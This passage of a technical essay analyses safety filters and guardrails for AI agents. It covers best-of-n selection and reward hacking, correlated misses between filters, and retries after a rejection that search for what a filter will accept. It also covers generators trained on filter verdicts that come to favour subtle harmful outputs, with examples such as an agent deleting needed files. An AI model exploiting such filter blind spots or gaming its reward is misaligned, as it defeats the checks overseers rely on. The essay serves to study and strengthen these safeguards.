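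Even a guardrail that estimates every risk correctly needs a threshold low enough for the number of actions it screens. The study also included such a guardrail, which knew the hidden pattern. It nearly eliminated explosions when the threshold was low enough, but not when the threshold allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of games would end in an explosion within 25 rounds.

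In a separate check without a guardrail, the agent chose actions at random and the researchers compared the cautious estimates with the true risks. When *r* was large, the estimates were too high much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of these overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, the estimates were usually too low. A filter can therefore overestimate the risk of most candidates and still have a high miss rate, because the miss rate counts only the harmful ones.

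### Harms that take many mistakes

The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which limits how much an output may add to the predicted risk, measures that risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* here is the predicted probability of harm. The system withholds the output if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

is at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 allows the odds to rise by just over 10%. If the risk of harm is already 10%, an output may add about one percentage point. If it is one in a million, an output may add only about one in ten million.

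The rule assumes that withholding an output is safe, which may not be true when an agent is halfway through a task. It is also applied to each output separately. If 100 outputs each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1 and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would grow to about 2%. The whole deployment therefore has its own limit, which Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing among the outputs. They leave it to the designers of a real system to show how the individual effects combine.

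Their main safety argument is about predictors that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. It covers harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human control or gaining great economic power. To cause such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many separate occasions, in ways that fit together.

The argument then compares predictors that fit the training data about equally well. The paper claims that before training only a tiny fraction of them, at most *R*, have errors in the right places to support one harmful plan. Training could make such predictors more common, by a factor of at most *C*. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most

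*C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Any increase in dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental correlation with something training does reward.

They illustrate the scale with a mental health chatbot. Suppose that harming 100 users would require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous turns with each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors wrongly approved any given turn, and these errors were independent, the fraction approving all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

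The figure depends almost entirely on independence, which the paper describes as a heuristic and doesn't assume in its theorem. A predictor that doesn't recognise one kind of manipulation could approve all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, 1% would be dangerous. The paper's formal argument allows for this through *R*, the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, but neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

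### Harms that take one mistake

The same numbers lead to the opposite conclusion if one approved turn is enough to cause the harm, as when an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records. With 10,000 dangerous turns and an independent 1% chance of error on each, the predictor would approve about 100 of them and would be practically certain to approve at least one. The argument about coordinated errors does not apply to such a case, which is one of the honest mistakes that the paper leaves out. The paper also leaves out the safety of agents built around the predictor.

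The paper's sections on objections nearly address this problem. One discusses why anybody should trust a predictor that only approximates the correct probabilities from limited data. The main reply is that approximation errors don't give the predictor a reason to steer the world towards harm. This answers a worry about hidden goals, but a predictor can make mistakes without having any goal. An appendix adds that operators can control misses by setting strict thresholds, adding safety margins for approximation error, and withholding outputs when the predictor is very uncertain.

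Those measures work for mistakes that the predictor has some reason to suspect. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare among the queries the predictor receives in use, though they acknowledge that some cases may remain after any finite amount of training. More computing power also can't make up for missing data, since even a perfect calculation may rate an action as safe if nothing in the data reveals the hazard. The paper leaves open whether the data would be sufficient.

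The *n*-fold limit gives part of the missing answer, although the paper doesn't make this connection. Suppose the predictor's estimate is too low by more than the safety margin for one in 100,000 of an ordinary generator's candidates. If the system chooses one of 100 candidates, the chance that it chooses one of these underestimated candidates is at most 0.1%. An attacker could search for the same rare cases and use them repeatedly. The absence of an attacker therefore makes a real difference for harms that a single mistake can cause, but the remaining risk depends on *h* and *m*.

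None of the experiments described so far measured *h* for an agent doing ordinary work. Measuring *h* and *m* separately looks much easier than measuring their product. If reviewers found no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen proposals, and the filter caught all of another 3,000 proposals known to be harmful, *h* and *m* would each be below 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming independent samples. Their product would then be below one in a million with at least 90% confidence. Showing this directly would take about three million proposals without a miss.

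The saving is smaller than it seems, though, because the 3,000 harmful proposals should come from the same generator. If fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, developers would have to search more than three million to find them. They can write artificial examples instead, but the filter may miss real harmful proposals more often than artificial ones, as Claude Code's filter did.

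## The view that the danger lies in how the accepted candidate is chosen

On this view, the number of harmful actions a filter misses matters less than how the agent chooses among the actions that pass. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the filter accepts 900, one of which is harmful. If the agent picks at random from the 900, it will almost certainly avoid the harmful one, but if it always takes the most promising action, it will pick the harmful one whenever that one looks best.

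The view draws on decision analysis and on experiments with reward models, which are trained to score another model's outputs. The experiments measured whether answers were correct or preferred, so applying their results to harm filters is an inference.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the best estimate usually has a good true value, but it also tends to have an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option should therefore turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options all have a true value of zero and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

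The same thing happens when a system picks the candidate with the lowest predicted harm. Suppose true harm follows a standard normal distribution across candidates, with zero as the average and lower values safer. Each prediction is the true harm plus an independent standard normal error, so predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lowest of 100 standard normal draws averages about −2.5, so the lowest of 100 predictions averages about −3.5. Because true harm and error vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, and the chosen candidate's true harm averages only about −1.8.

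The prediction for the chosen candidate is badly biased, but a lower prediction always means lower expected harm here, so no other rule based on these predictions would choose better. Average true harm also falls as the number of candidates grows, from zero with one candidate to −1.1 with ten, −1.8 with 100 and −2.3 with 1,000, while the bias grows by the same amounts.

The bias can be largest when the choice matters least. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, give results for three options at different distances apart. The expected disappointment is highest, at 0.85, when all three are equally good. When their true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

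*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, and shows that the best correction depends on which of them matters to the decision-maker. For a harm filter, regret matters when the system picks a candidate, while bias matters when an operator compares the winner's predicted harm with a fixed limit or adds up predictions to judge the risk of a whole deployment.

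### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what was known about the options beforehand. If true values and errors are both normal, this means multiplying the estimate's distance from the average by

τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and *s* that of the errors. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on optimizing prompts, uses this factor to correct a measured gain of 29.4% that selection had inflated. In the example with 100 candidates the factor is one half, which turns the prediction of −3.5 into the correct average of −1.8.

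The corrected figure is the posterior mean, which is a candidate's average true harm given all the data. This figure is still correct on average for the winner, however many candidates there are. The system chose the winner using the same data, so knowing which candidate has the lowest prediction adds no information about its true harm.

It doesn't hold if the choice uses information that the posterior leaves out. Suppose a system chooses candidates by task score, and harmful shortcuts tend to score well. A predictor that ignores the task score will then underestimate the harm of the chosen candidates, even if its predictions are right on average across all candidates.

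A posterior based on wrong assumptions is also biased after selection. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of two, the correct factor is one fifth, not one half. The lowest of 100 predictions would average −5.6, and multiplying by one half would give −2.8, when the true average is −1.1. The same candidate would still be chosen, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor keeps the candidates in the same order.

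The choice does get worse if predictions are more accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 50 candidates of a familiar kind and 2 for 50 of an unfamiliar kind. The candidate with the lowest raw prediction is nearly always unfamiliar, and its true harm averages about −1.0. With the correct factor applied to each kind, the candidate with the lowest corrected prediction is usually familiar, and its true harm averages about −2.0.

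Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true values, arguably more so after selection. Their method for online experiments at Meta gives each experiment its own correction factor. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report that the method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

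### Errors with heavy tails

More candidates improve the choice only as long as an extreme prediction still indicates low harm. This can fail when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extreme prediction is then most likely due to one huge error, so it gives almost no information about the candidate.

The next table adds a simple version of this problem to the normal example. One candidate in 1,000 gets an extremely low harm prediction, regardless of its true harm.

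| Candidates | Lowest prediction, normal errors | True harm of the choice, normal errors | True harm of the choice, with rare absurd errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 100 | −3.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | −5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

The absurd errors make almost no difference with ten candidates, but with 10,000 at least one is almost certain to occur. The winner is then no safer or more dangerous than a candidate picked at random, because these errors are as likely for harmless candidates as for harmful ones.

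Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for training. Developers often train a model to earn high reward while penalizing it for moving far from the original model. Loosening the penalty can make the model's true usefulness arbitrarily high if the reward's errors have light tails, but if they have heavy tails, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may not.

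*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-*n* selection when true quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's true quality keeps rising towards the limit as *n* grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off at a value above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of a random candidate.

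That return can occur at far more candidates than a test includes. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom it has. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

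Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than random if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. In one simulation with such errors, adding candidates eventually lowered quality even though the scores ranked outputs with 83% accuracy. A harm predictor could have the same flaw, because its training data may contain few harmful candidates and its errors on them may therefore be larger.

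### Three ways to choose among accepted candidates

In the earlier case of 1,000 proposed actions, ten were harmful, and there was about a 1% chance of the filter accepting a harmful one. If the filter also accepts nearly all the harmless ones, the chance that the agent carries out a harmful action depends on how it chooses among the accepted actions.

| Rule for choosing | How the misses look | Chance of carrying out a harmful action |
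|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 0.001% |
| Lowest predicted harm | predictions just below the threshold | practically zero |
| Lowest predicted harm | absurdly low predictions | 0.6% |
| Highest task score | scores like those of other candidates | 0.001% |
| Highest task score | scores two standard deviations higher on average | 0.12% |
| Highest task score | always the highest score | 1% |

Random choice is no more likely to pick a given miss than any other action that passed the filter. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted harm is much safer than random choice if the misses only just got past the filter, since hundreds of harmless actions will have lower predictions. If the misses come from rare absurd errors, as in the previous table, the same rule is about 600 times as risky as random choice. In either case, the action with the lowest predicted harm may do nothing useful.

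Most agents are meant to complete tasks, so choosing by task score is the natural rule. This rule favors the harmful actions that the filter missed when what makes an action harmful also makes it effective. For example, deleting a file that is in the way may finish a task faster than working around it. Similarly, in the simulated slot machine that Bengio and colleagues used, the most rewarding arms were the most likely to explode. Even if the filter catches nearly all such actions, the few it misses will have an advantage over the other accepted candidates. None of these rules can raise the chance of choosing a harmful action above the limit of about 1% set by *n* × *h* × *m*.

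Harmful actions can have this advantage even without a higher average score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the wrong answers' scores are lower on average but more spread out, correct answers tend to win when there are few candidates, but wrong ones tend to win when there are many.

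The same calculation applies to a single miss. Suppose its score averages one standard deviation below the scores of the harmless actions but varies twice as much. With one harmless competitor, it wins about a third of the time, less than the half expected under random choice. Among ten accepted actions, it wins about 12% of the time, close to the random 10%. Among 1,000, it wins 1.8% of the time, 18 times the random rate.

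Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Nobody has reported the same measurement for harmful and harmless actions that passed a filter, so it is unknown whether the harmful actions a real filter misses also have more widely spread scores.

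### When more candidates make the result worse

When ties are rare, best-of-*n* selection multiplies an output's probability by about *n* × *F*^(*n*−1), where *F* is the share of outputs that score no higher. With 64 candidates, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of outputs by score.

The logarithm of this factor, averaged over winners, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence mentioned earlier. Since log *F* averages −1/*n* for the winner, the result is

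log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula is exact for percentiles when no two outputs have the same score. Ties can only lower the divergence between the outputs themselves, so in general the formula gives an upper limit on that divergence.

The divergence limit restricts how far selection moves the whole distribution, not how much more likely it makes one particular outcome. For 1,000 candidates, the limit of 5.9 would by itself allow a one-in-a-million outcome to become 48% likely, while the *n*-fold limit keeps it to 0.1% at most. The divergence is therefore a poor measure of safety for rare harms.

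Whether more candidates help depends on how true quality varies with score percentile. Suppose quality rises steadily from zero at the bottom to 0.99 at the 99th percentile, then is zero above that because the top 1% of scores all come from outputs that exploit a flaw. The average quality of the winner is 0.49 with one candidate, 0.81 with ten, 0.36 with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. It peaks at nine or ten candidates, even though the scores rank the other 99% of outputs perfectly.

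In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study when this rise and fall must happen and conclude that, for any bounded measure of quality, average true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. That is too broad, since the average can rise, fall and rise again when the quality curve has two separate peaks. Gui and colleagues instead prove that the average never changes direction more often than the quality curve does.

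As the number of candidates grows, the average quality of the chosen candidate must therefore rise and then fall if two conditions hold. The first is that quality has a single peak and falls before the top of the score range. The second is that choosing from two candidates gives better quality on average than taking just one. If the first condition holds but the second doesn't, selection lowers average quality or at best leaves it unchanged. If quality never falls as the score rises, adding candidates never lowers the average.

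Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already studied this decline in 2023 and called it reward-model over-optimization. They trained reward models on the preferences of another reward model, which stood in for true quality. Khalaf and colleagues used the same design, with a generator of 1.4 billion parameters and reward models of only 44 million. In some settings true quality rose and then fell, and in others any selection lowered it. Experiments with such small models can show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in current systems.

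The newer evidence suggests the problem is uncommon but can be severe. Gui and colleagues looked at 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average, and all six involved writing short Python programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, accuracy was highest without selection and fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The answers come from a benchmark published in 2024, so newer reward models may do better.

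No one was trying to fool the reward models in these experiments, so selection alone can expose a flaw in a score. But the harm was that wrong programs outscored correct ones, and wrong programs are common. If an agent's misses are very rare, this kind of decline would appear only with far more candidates.

### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before accuracy begins to decline. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on the number of candidates for each combination using half of the data, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limits raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six with a faulty top eighth.

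Their check on the top scores, tail calibration, compares the true quality of the highest-scoring outputs with the overall average. It scored 0.98 at predicting where a limit would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, so there is little evidence that the new measure predicts better. Unlike ranking accuracy, though, it shows which numbers of candidates are risky.

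The check needs outputs whose true quality is known, and it can't certify more candidates than the test contained. Both requirements are harder to meet when screening for harmful actions than when screening for wrong programs, because harmful actions are likely to be much rarer.

Yano and colleagues avoid the need for labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores of the candidates drawn so far. They treat the group with the higher mean as correct. If the lower group has a wider spread, sampling stops at about

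exp( (*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²) )

candidates, though never before 32. Here *μ* and *σ* are the means and standard deviations of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. On the problems where accuracy declined with more candidates, this rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-*n* selection and used fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, it brought no gain.

The formula is very sensitive to the estimated spreads. If the means are one apart and the correct answers have a standard deviation of one, it gives about seven candidates when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. It also leaves out how common each group is, which matters little when both are common but would make the formula useless for rare misses. With means one apart and standard deviations of one and two, the formula puts the crossover at about two candidates.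 If misses make up only one in 100,000 accepted candidates, Yano and colleagues' fuller equation puts it at about 40 million.

Soft best-of-*n* selection is an alternative that keeps all *n* candidates but doesn't always take the top one. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to *e*^(λ × score), so a small λ is close to random choice and a large one is close to best-of-*n*. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the scores so that they misranked the top 5%. With around 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-*n*. Finding that λ takes a one-time calibration on outputs whose true quality is known. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a similar soft rule did about as well as a fixed limit.

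### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic rule marks a candidate down when its score is uncertain. For harm predictions, that means adding a penalty to the predicted harm, and the penalty has to be large enough to change the candidates' order. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates, adding one standard deviation of error to each prediction would still usually select an unfamiliar candidate, while adding two would select a familiar one more often than not.

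Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the uncertainty without labelled data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They call this penalty "caution".

They tested it with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per question. The network learned only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

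| Benchmark | Reward model, best *n* | Reward model, *n* = 512 | Caution alone, *n* = 512 | Both, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer worked better alone than in combination with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently a poor guide on those two, so the results there show the value of avoiding unusual answers more than that of correcting a good score.

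The method requires two additional network passes per candidate, which can run in parallel and use about as much compute as scoring the candidate. The operator must also choose how much weight to give the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. An operator without labelled results would have little basis for choosing between these weights.

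If an agent's usual proposals are harmless, penalizing unusual ones should remove many of the strange actions that a harm predictor misjudges. The penalty would do less to prevent mistakes that look like normal work. For example, an agent that treats a shared folder as its own may propose deleting a file there, and the penalty wouldn't apply because the deletion looks typical.

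## What decides whether the attack results carry over

The three views use the same arithmetic but differ on the facts. They differ on whether harmful candidates come evenly from all tasks or mostly from a few, and on whether a filter's misses are scattered or concentrated on the same kinds of candidate. They also differ on whether the system stops or tries again after a rejection, and whether training has shaped the generator around the filter. Nobody has settled these facts for AI agents, but developers could measure all of them.

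### How the harmful rate varies between tasks

Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks. On 990 of them, one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and on the other ten, one in ten is. The average harmful rate is 0.11%, but no task has a rate close to that. The ten risky tasks produce 91% of the harmful candidates. If the filter misses 1% of harmful candidates on every task and the agent draws 100 candidates per task, the chance that at least one harmful candidate gets through is 9.5% on a risky task and 0.01% on any other.

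The power law's exponent depends on the requests with *p* near zero, but when the total risk is small, most of it comes from the few tasks where *h* × *m* is highest. So a developer who knew the exponent exactly would still know almost nothing about those tasks.

Small tests can easily miss the risky tasks. A test of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of including none of them, however many candidates it draws for each task. It would then measure a harmful rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the true average. A test needs about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one risky task.

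The filter may also do worse on the risky tasks. If it misses 20% of harmful candidates there and 1% elsewhere, its average miss rate over tasks is 1.2%. Multiplying that by the average harmful rate gives an estimate of 0.0013% for the share of candidates that are both harmful and accepted, but the true share is 0.02%, about 15 times higher. Pooling all the harmful candidates before calculating the miss rate avoids this error, but only if the test contains harmful candidates in the same proportions as the generator produces them.

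Verifiers' error rates are linked to the task in this way. On difficult science questions, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.65 between a question's difficulty and how often language-model judges accepted wrong answers to it. With 64 candidates per question, asking for nine verdicts instead of one produced a gain of 4.8 percentage points. The predicted gain was 10 points when the forecast ignored this link and 4.6 when it used each question's own error rates.

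Nobody seems to have published the distribution of *h* across an agent's ordinary tasks. The nearest evidence on harm comes from requests that were themselves harmful. Angell and colleagues found that the safety ranking of models can change when testers count the requests that produce a harmful answer on any of several attempts, rather than on a single attempt.

A developer could measure how evenly harmful proposals are spread across tasks by drawing about ten proposals on each of several thousand tasks from real use. There would be too many for people to review them all, so they could review every proposal that a very strict filter flags and a random sample of the rest, giving the sampled ones more weight to account for those left out. If 1% of tasks produced most of the harmful proposals, the operator could hand those tasks to a person. If the harmful proposals were spread evenly, only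 a better filter or fewer candidates would help.

### Whether misses are independent

Some filters, especially those built from language models, can give different verdicts on the same candidate. Calling such a filter several times and rejecting the candidate if any call flags it reduces misses, but it can't catch harmful candidates that pass every time. If every harmful candidate has a 10% chance of passing each call, two calls let through 1% and three let through 0.1%. If instead 5% of harmful candidates always pass and the rest pass about 5% of the time, one call still lets through 10%, but two let through 5.3%, and no number of calls gets below 5%.

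The candidates that always pass a filter are its blind spot, which can be very large in practice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests safety classifiers on the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier from Meta, misjudged more than 99% of the harmful answers that followed harmless prompts, although the harm was usually evident from the answer itself. This case is relevant because an ordinary generator's harmful candidates mostly follow harmless requests. The figure comes from one benchmark and an older classifier, but a filter with such a blind spot would miss nearly all similar candidates, however many the generator proposed.

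Adding a second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that read the same input. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a harmful candidate is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √( *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂) ).

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term. The table shows how much the second term adds when the filters are equally good.

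| Miss rate of each filter | Both miss, no correlation | Both miss, correlation 0.1 | Both miss, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Multiplying the filters' miss rates to estimate how often both miss becomes more misleading as the filters improve. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, adding a second filter with a miss rate of 0.1% removes 60% of the first one's misses, not the 99.9% that multiplying would predict.

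A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for closely related models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that were trained from the same base model and differed only in their random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel helped only about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge.

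Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. With *k* judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Part of this may reflect the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people who were sometimes almost evenly split.

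Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on the same kind of task. They also had a panel rate 1,000 online comments for toxicity, a task closer to screening for harm. On a separate measure of how varied the judges' errors were, that panel scored 2.8, while the language panels scored 4.2 to 6.5. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but it gives no reason to expect harm filters to be more independent than other judges.

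Choosing filters from different companies does not reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Li and colleagues improved their panels by replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

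All these studies measured errors in general, but the formula for two filters uses the correlation between their misses on harmful candidates alone, so using the studies' figures in it is an inference. A moderate test would be enough to measure that correlation. If each filter misses 1% of harmful candidates and the misses are independent, the chance that at least two of 1,000 harmful candidates get past both filters is about 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.4, it is about 91%. The 1,000 candidates would have to be harmful proposals from the generator in question, and varied enough that the same mistake isn't repeated many times.

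### What happens after a rejection

A system that abandons the task when the filter rejects its first candidate acts on a harmful one with probability *h* × *m*. If the system instead hands the rejected candidate to a person, that person may approve a harmful one. If the filter misses 1% of harmful candidates and the person approves 5% of those the filter blocks, about 6% of harmful candidates get through, most of them because the person approved them.

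A person may well approve that many blocked actions, because almost everything the filter blocks could be harmless. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and the filter had the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode, about one blocked action in 50 would be dangerous. A reviewer who had just approved 49 harmless actions might not look closely at the next.

A system can also discard the rejected candidate and draw a fresh one without telling the generator about the rejection. The generator then can't adapt to the rejection, but the rejection is still evidence about the task. In the example with ten risky tasks in 1,000, suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful candidates and wrongly rejects 0.4% of harmless ones. Before any rejection, the next candidate has a 0.11% chance of being harmful. After one rejection, that chance rises to 2%, because the task is now much more likely to be risky. After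 three rejections in a row, the task is almost certainly risky.

That is a good argument for stopping after a few consecutive rejections, as Claude Code does after three. But the calculation assumes false alarms are independent. If the filter misclassifies a harmless task, it may reject every candidate for the same reason, and three rejections are then much weaker evidence.

The last possibility is to tell the generator about the refusal and let it try again. This can make the next candidate safer, since the generator may not have known that an action was forbidden. But it can also make things worse, because the generator may turn to other forbidden actions once the permitted ones seem exhausted, which raises *h*, or present the same action in a way that the filter doesn't recognise, which raises *m*. Neither requires any intention to deceive, since a generator that keeps trying to finish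 its task and drops whatever the filter has blocked is in effect searching for something the filter will accept.

The formula for repeated attempts fails for informed retries because it needs independent attempts with a constant *p*. The *n*-fold limit doesn't need independence, but the form *n* × *h* × *m* assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being harmful and accepted. If informed retries change that chance, the limit is the sum of the separate chances. With *h* and *m* both at 1%, the limit for ten ordinary draws is 0.1%. If each rejection doubled the chance for the next candidate, the limit would be about 10%.

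There is little evidence on how large the change is in practice. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that filters candidates for safety and then picks the one with the highest reward score. They warn that using earlier verdicts to guide later candidates may amplify the filter's errors more, but their results cover only independent candidates.

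A randomised trial in a sandbox could measure the effect. After each rejection, the system would randomly either tell the generator why the filter had refused or draw a fresh candidate without mentioning the refusal. Reviewers would then judge the next proposal, whether or not the filter accepted it. The trial needs the fresh draws as a comparison because rejections are more common on risky tasks, so the next candidate would look more dangerous even if the generator had learned nothing.

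### Whether the generator has trained on the verdicts

Training can turn an ordinary generator into something like an attacker without giving it an attacker's goal. In the simplest case, a developer trains the generator to imitate the outputs that the filter accepts. Suppose 1% of the generator's candidates are harmful. Of these, 99% are obvious, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The other 1% are subtle, and the filter misses 90% of them. Overall, the filter misses about 1% of harmful candidates.

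If the generator learns to reproduce the accepted outputs exactly, its harmful rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. But nearly all the remaining harmful candidates are the subtle kind, so the filter's miss rate rises from 1% to 81%. The share of candidates that are both harmful and accepted therefore falls by less than a fifth. A developer who multiplied the new harmful rate by the old miss rate would underestimate this share by a factor of about 80.

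Here training hardly changed how common subtle harmful outputs were. If such outputs also do better at the task, training can make them much more common. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is subtly harmful and each round of training doubles the odds of producing one. After ten rounds, about 9% of candidates are subtly harmful, and the *n*-fold limit does not prevent this increase.

A grader's verdict can also influence a model through the training reward. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplied helpfulness by safety, so an unsafe answer that the grader mistook for safe would have earned its full reward for helpfulness. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 learned to exploit such mistakes. But if a developer later used the same grader as a filter, or one trained on the same data, the harmful answers it missed would be the ones that training had least discouraged.

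*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) deliberately trains a generator on a safety classifier's scores, rewarding outputs far from the classifier's threshold on either side. The aim is to produce outputs that the classifier can confidently classify as safe or unsafe. This should reduce borderline mistakes, but it can't correct confident ones, because a harmful output that the classifier rates as very safe is also far from the threshold and earns the same reward as a harmless one.

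Developers can also select for evasion without training on the filter's verdicts. If a team compares 20 versions of a generator and releases the one with the fewest rejections, that version may propose less harm, or its harmful proposals may just be harder to recognise. The team can't tell which from the rejection count. This selection is much weaker than training because the team only picks among versions that already exist.

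A sensible precaution is to keep one filter out of training and use it only in deployment. That filter must also make different mistakes from the one used in training, which is doubtful if both learned from the same data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring the errors that evaluators share on outputs the trained generator can reach, rather than assuming evaluators are independent because they have different names or developers. Comparing evaluators can't reveal an error that they all make.

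To find out whether training has had this effect, a developer could save copies of the generator at several stages, give them the same tasks, and have people label the harmful proposals. If the miss rate rose for the filter used in training but stayed steady for the filter kept out of it, that would be strong evidence that the generator had adapted to the first filter. If both miss rates rose, the filters might share a blind spot, or the generator's remaining mistakes might have become harder to recognise.

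### The required miss rate and its price

A designer who has measured *h* can work out how good the filter needs to be. The chance of acting on a harmful candidate is at most *n* × *h* × *m*, so keeping it below a tolerated level *e* requires

*m* ≤ *e* / (*nh*).

The price is false alarms. A simple model gives harmless and harmful candidates normally distributed risk scores, each with a standard deviation of one, with the harmful average *d* units higher. The false-alarm rate is then

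1 − Φ(*d* + *z*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and *z* is the point with Φ(*z*) = *m*. The table uses *d* = 3 and tolerates a 0.1% chance of harm per decision.

| Candidates per decision | Harmful rate | Highest acceptable miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 25% |
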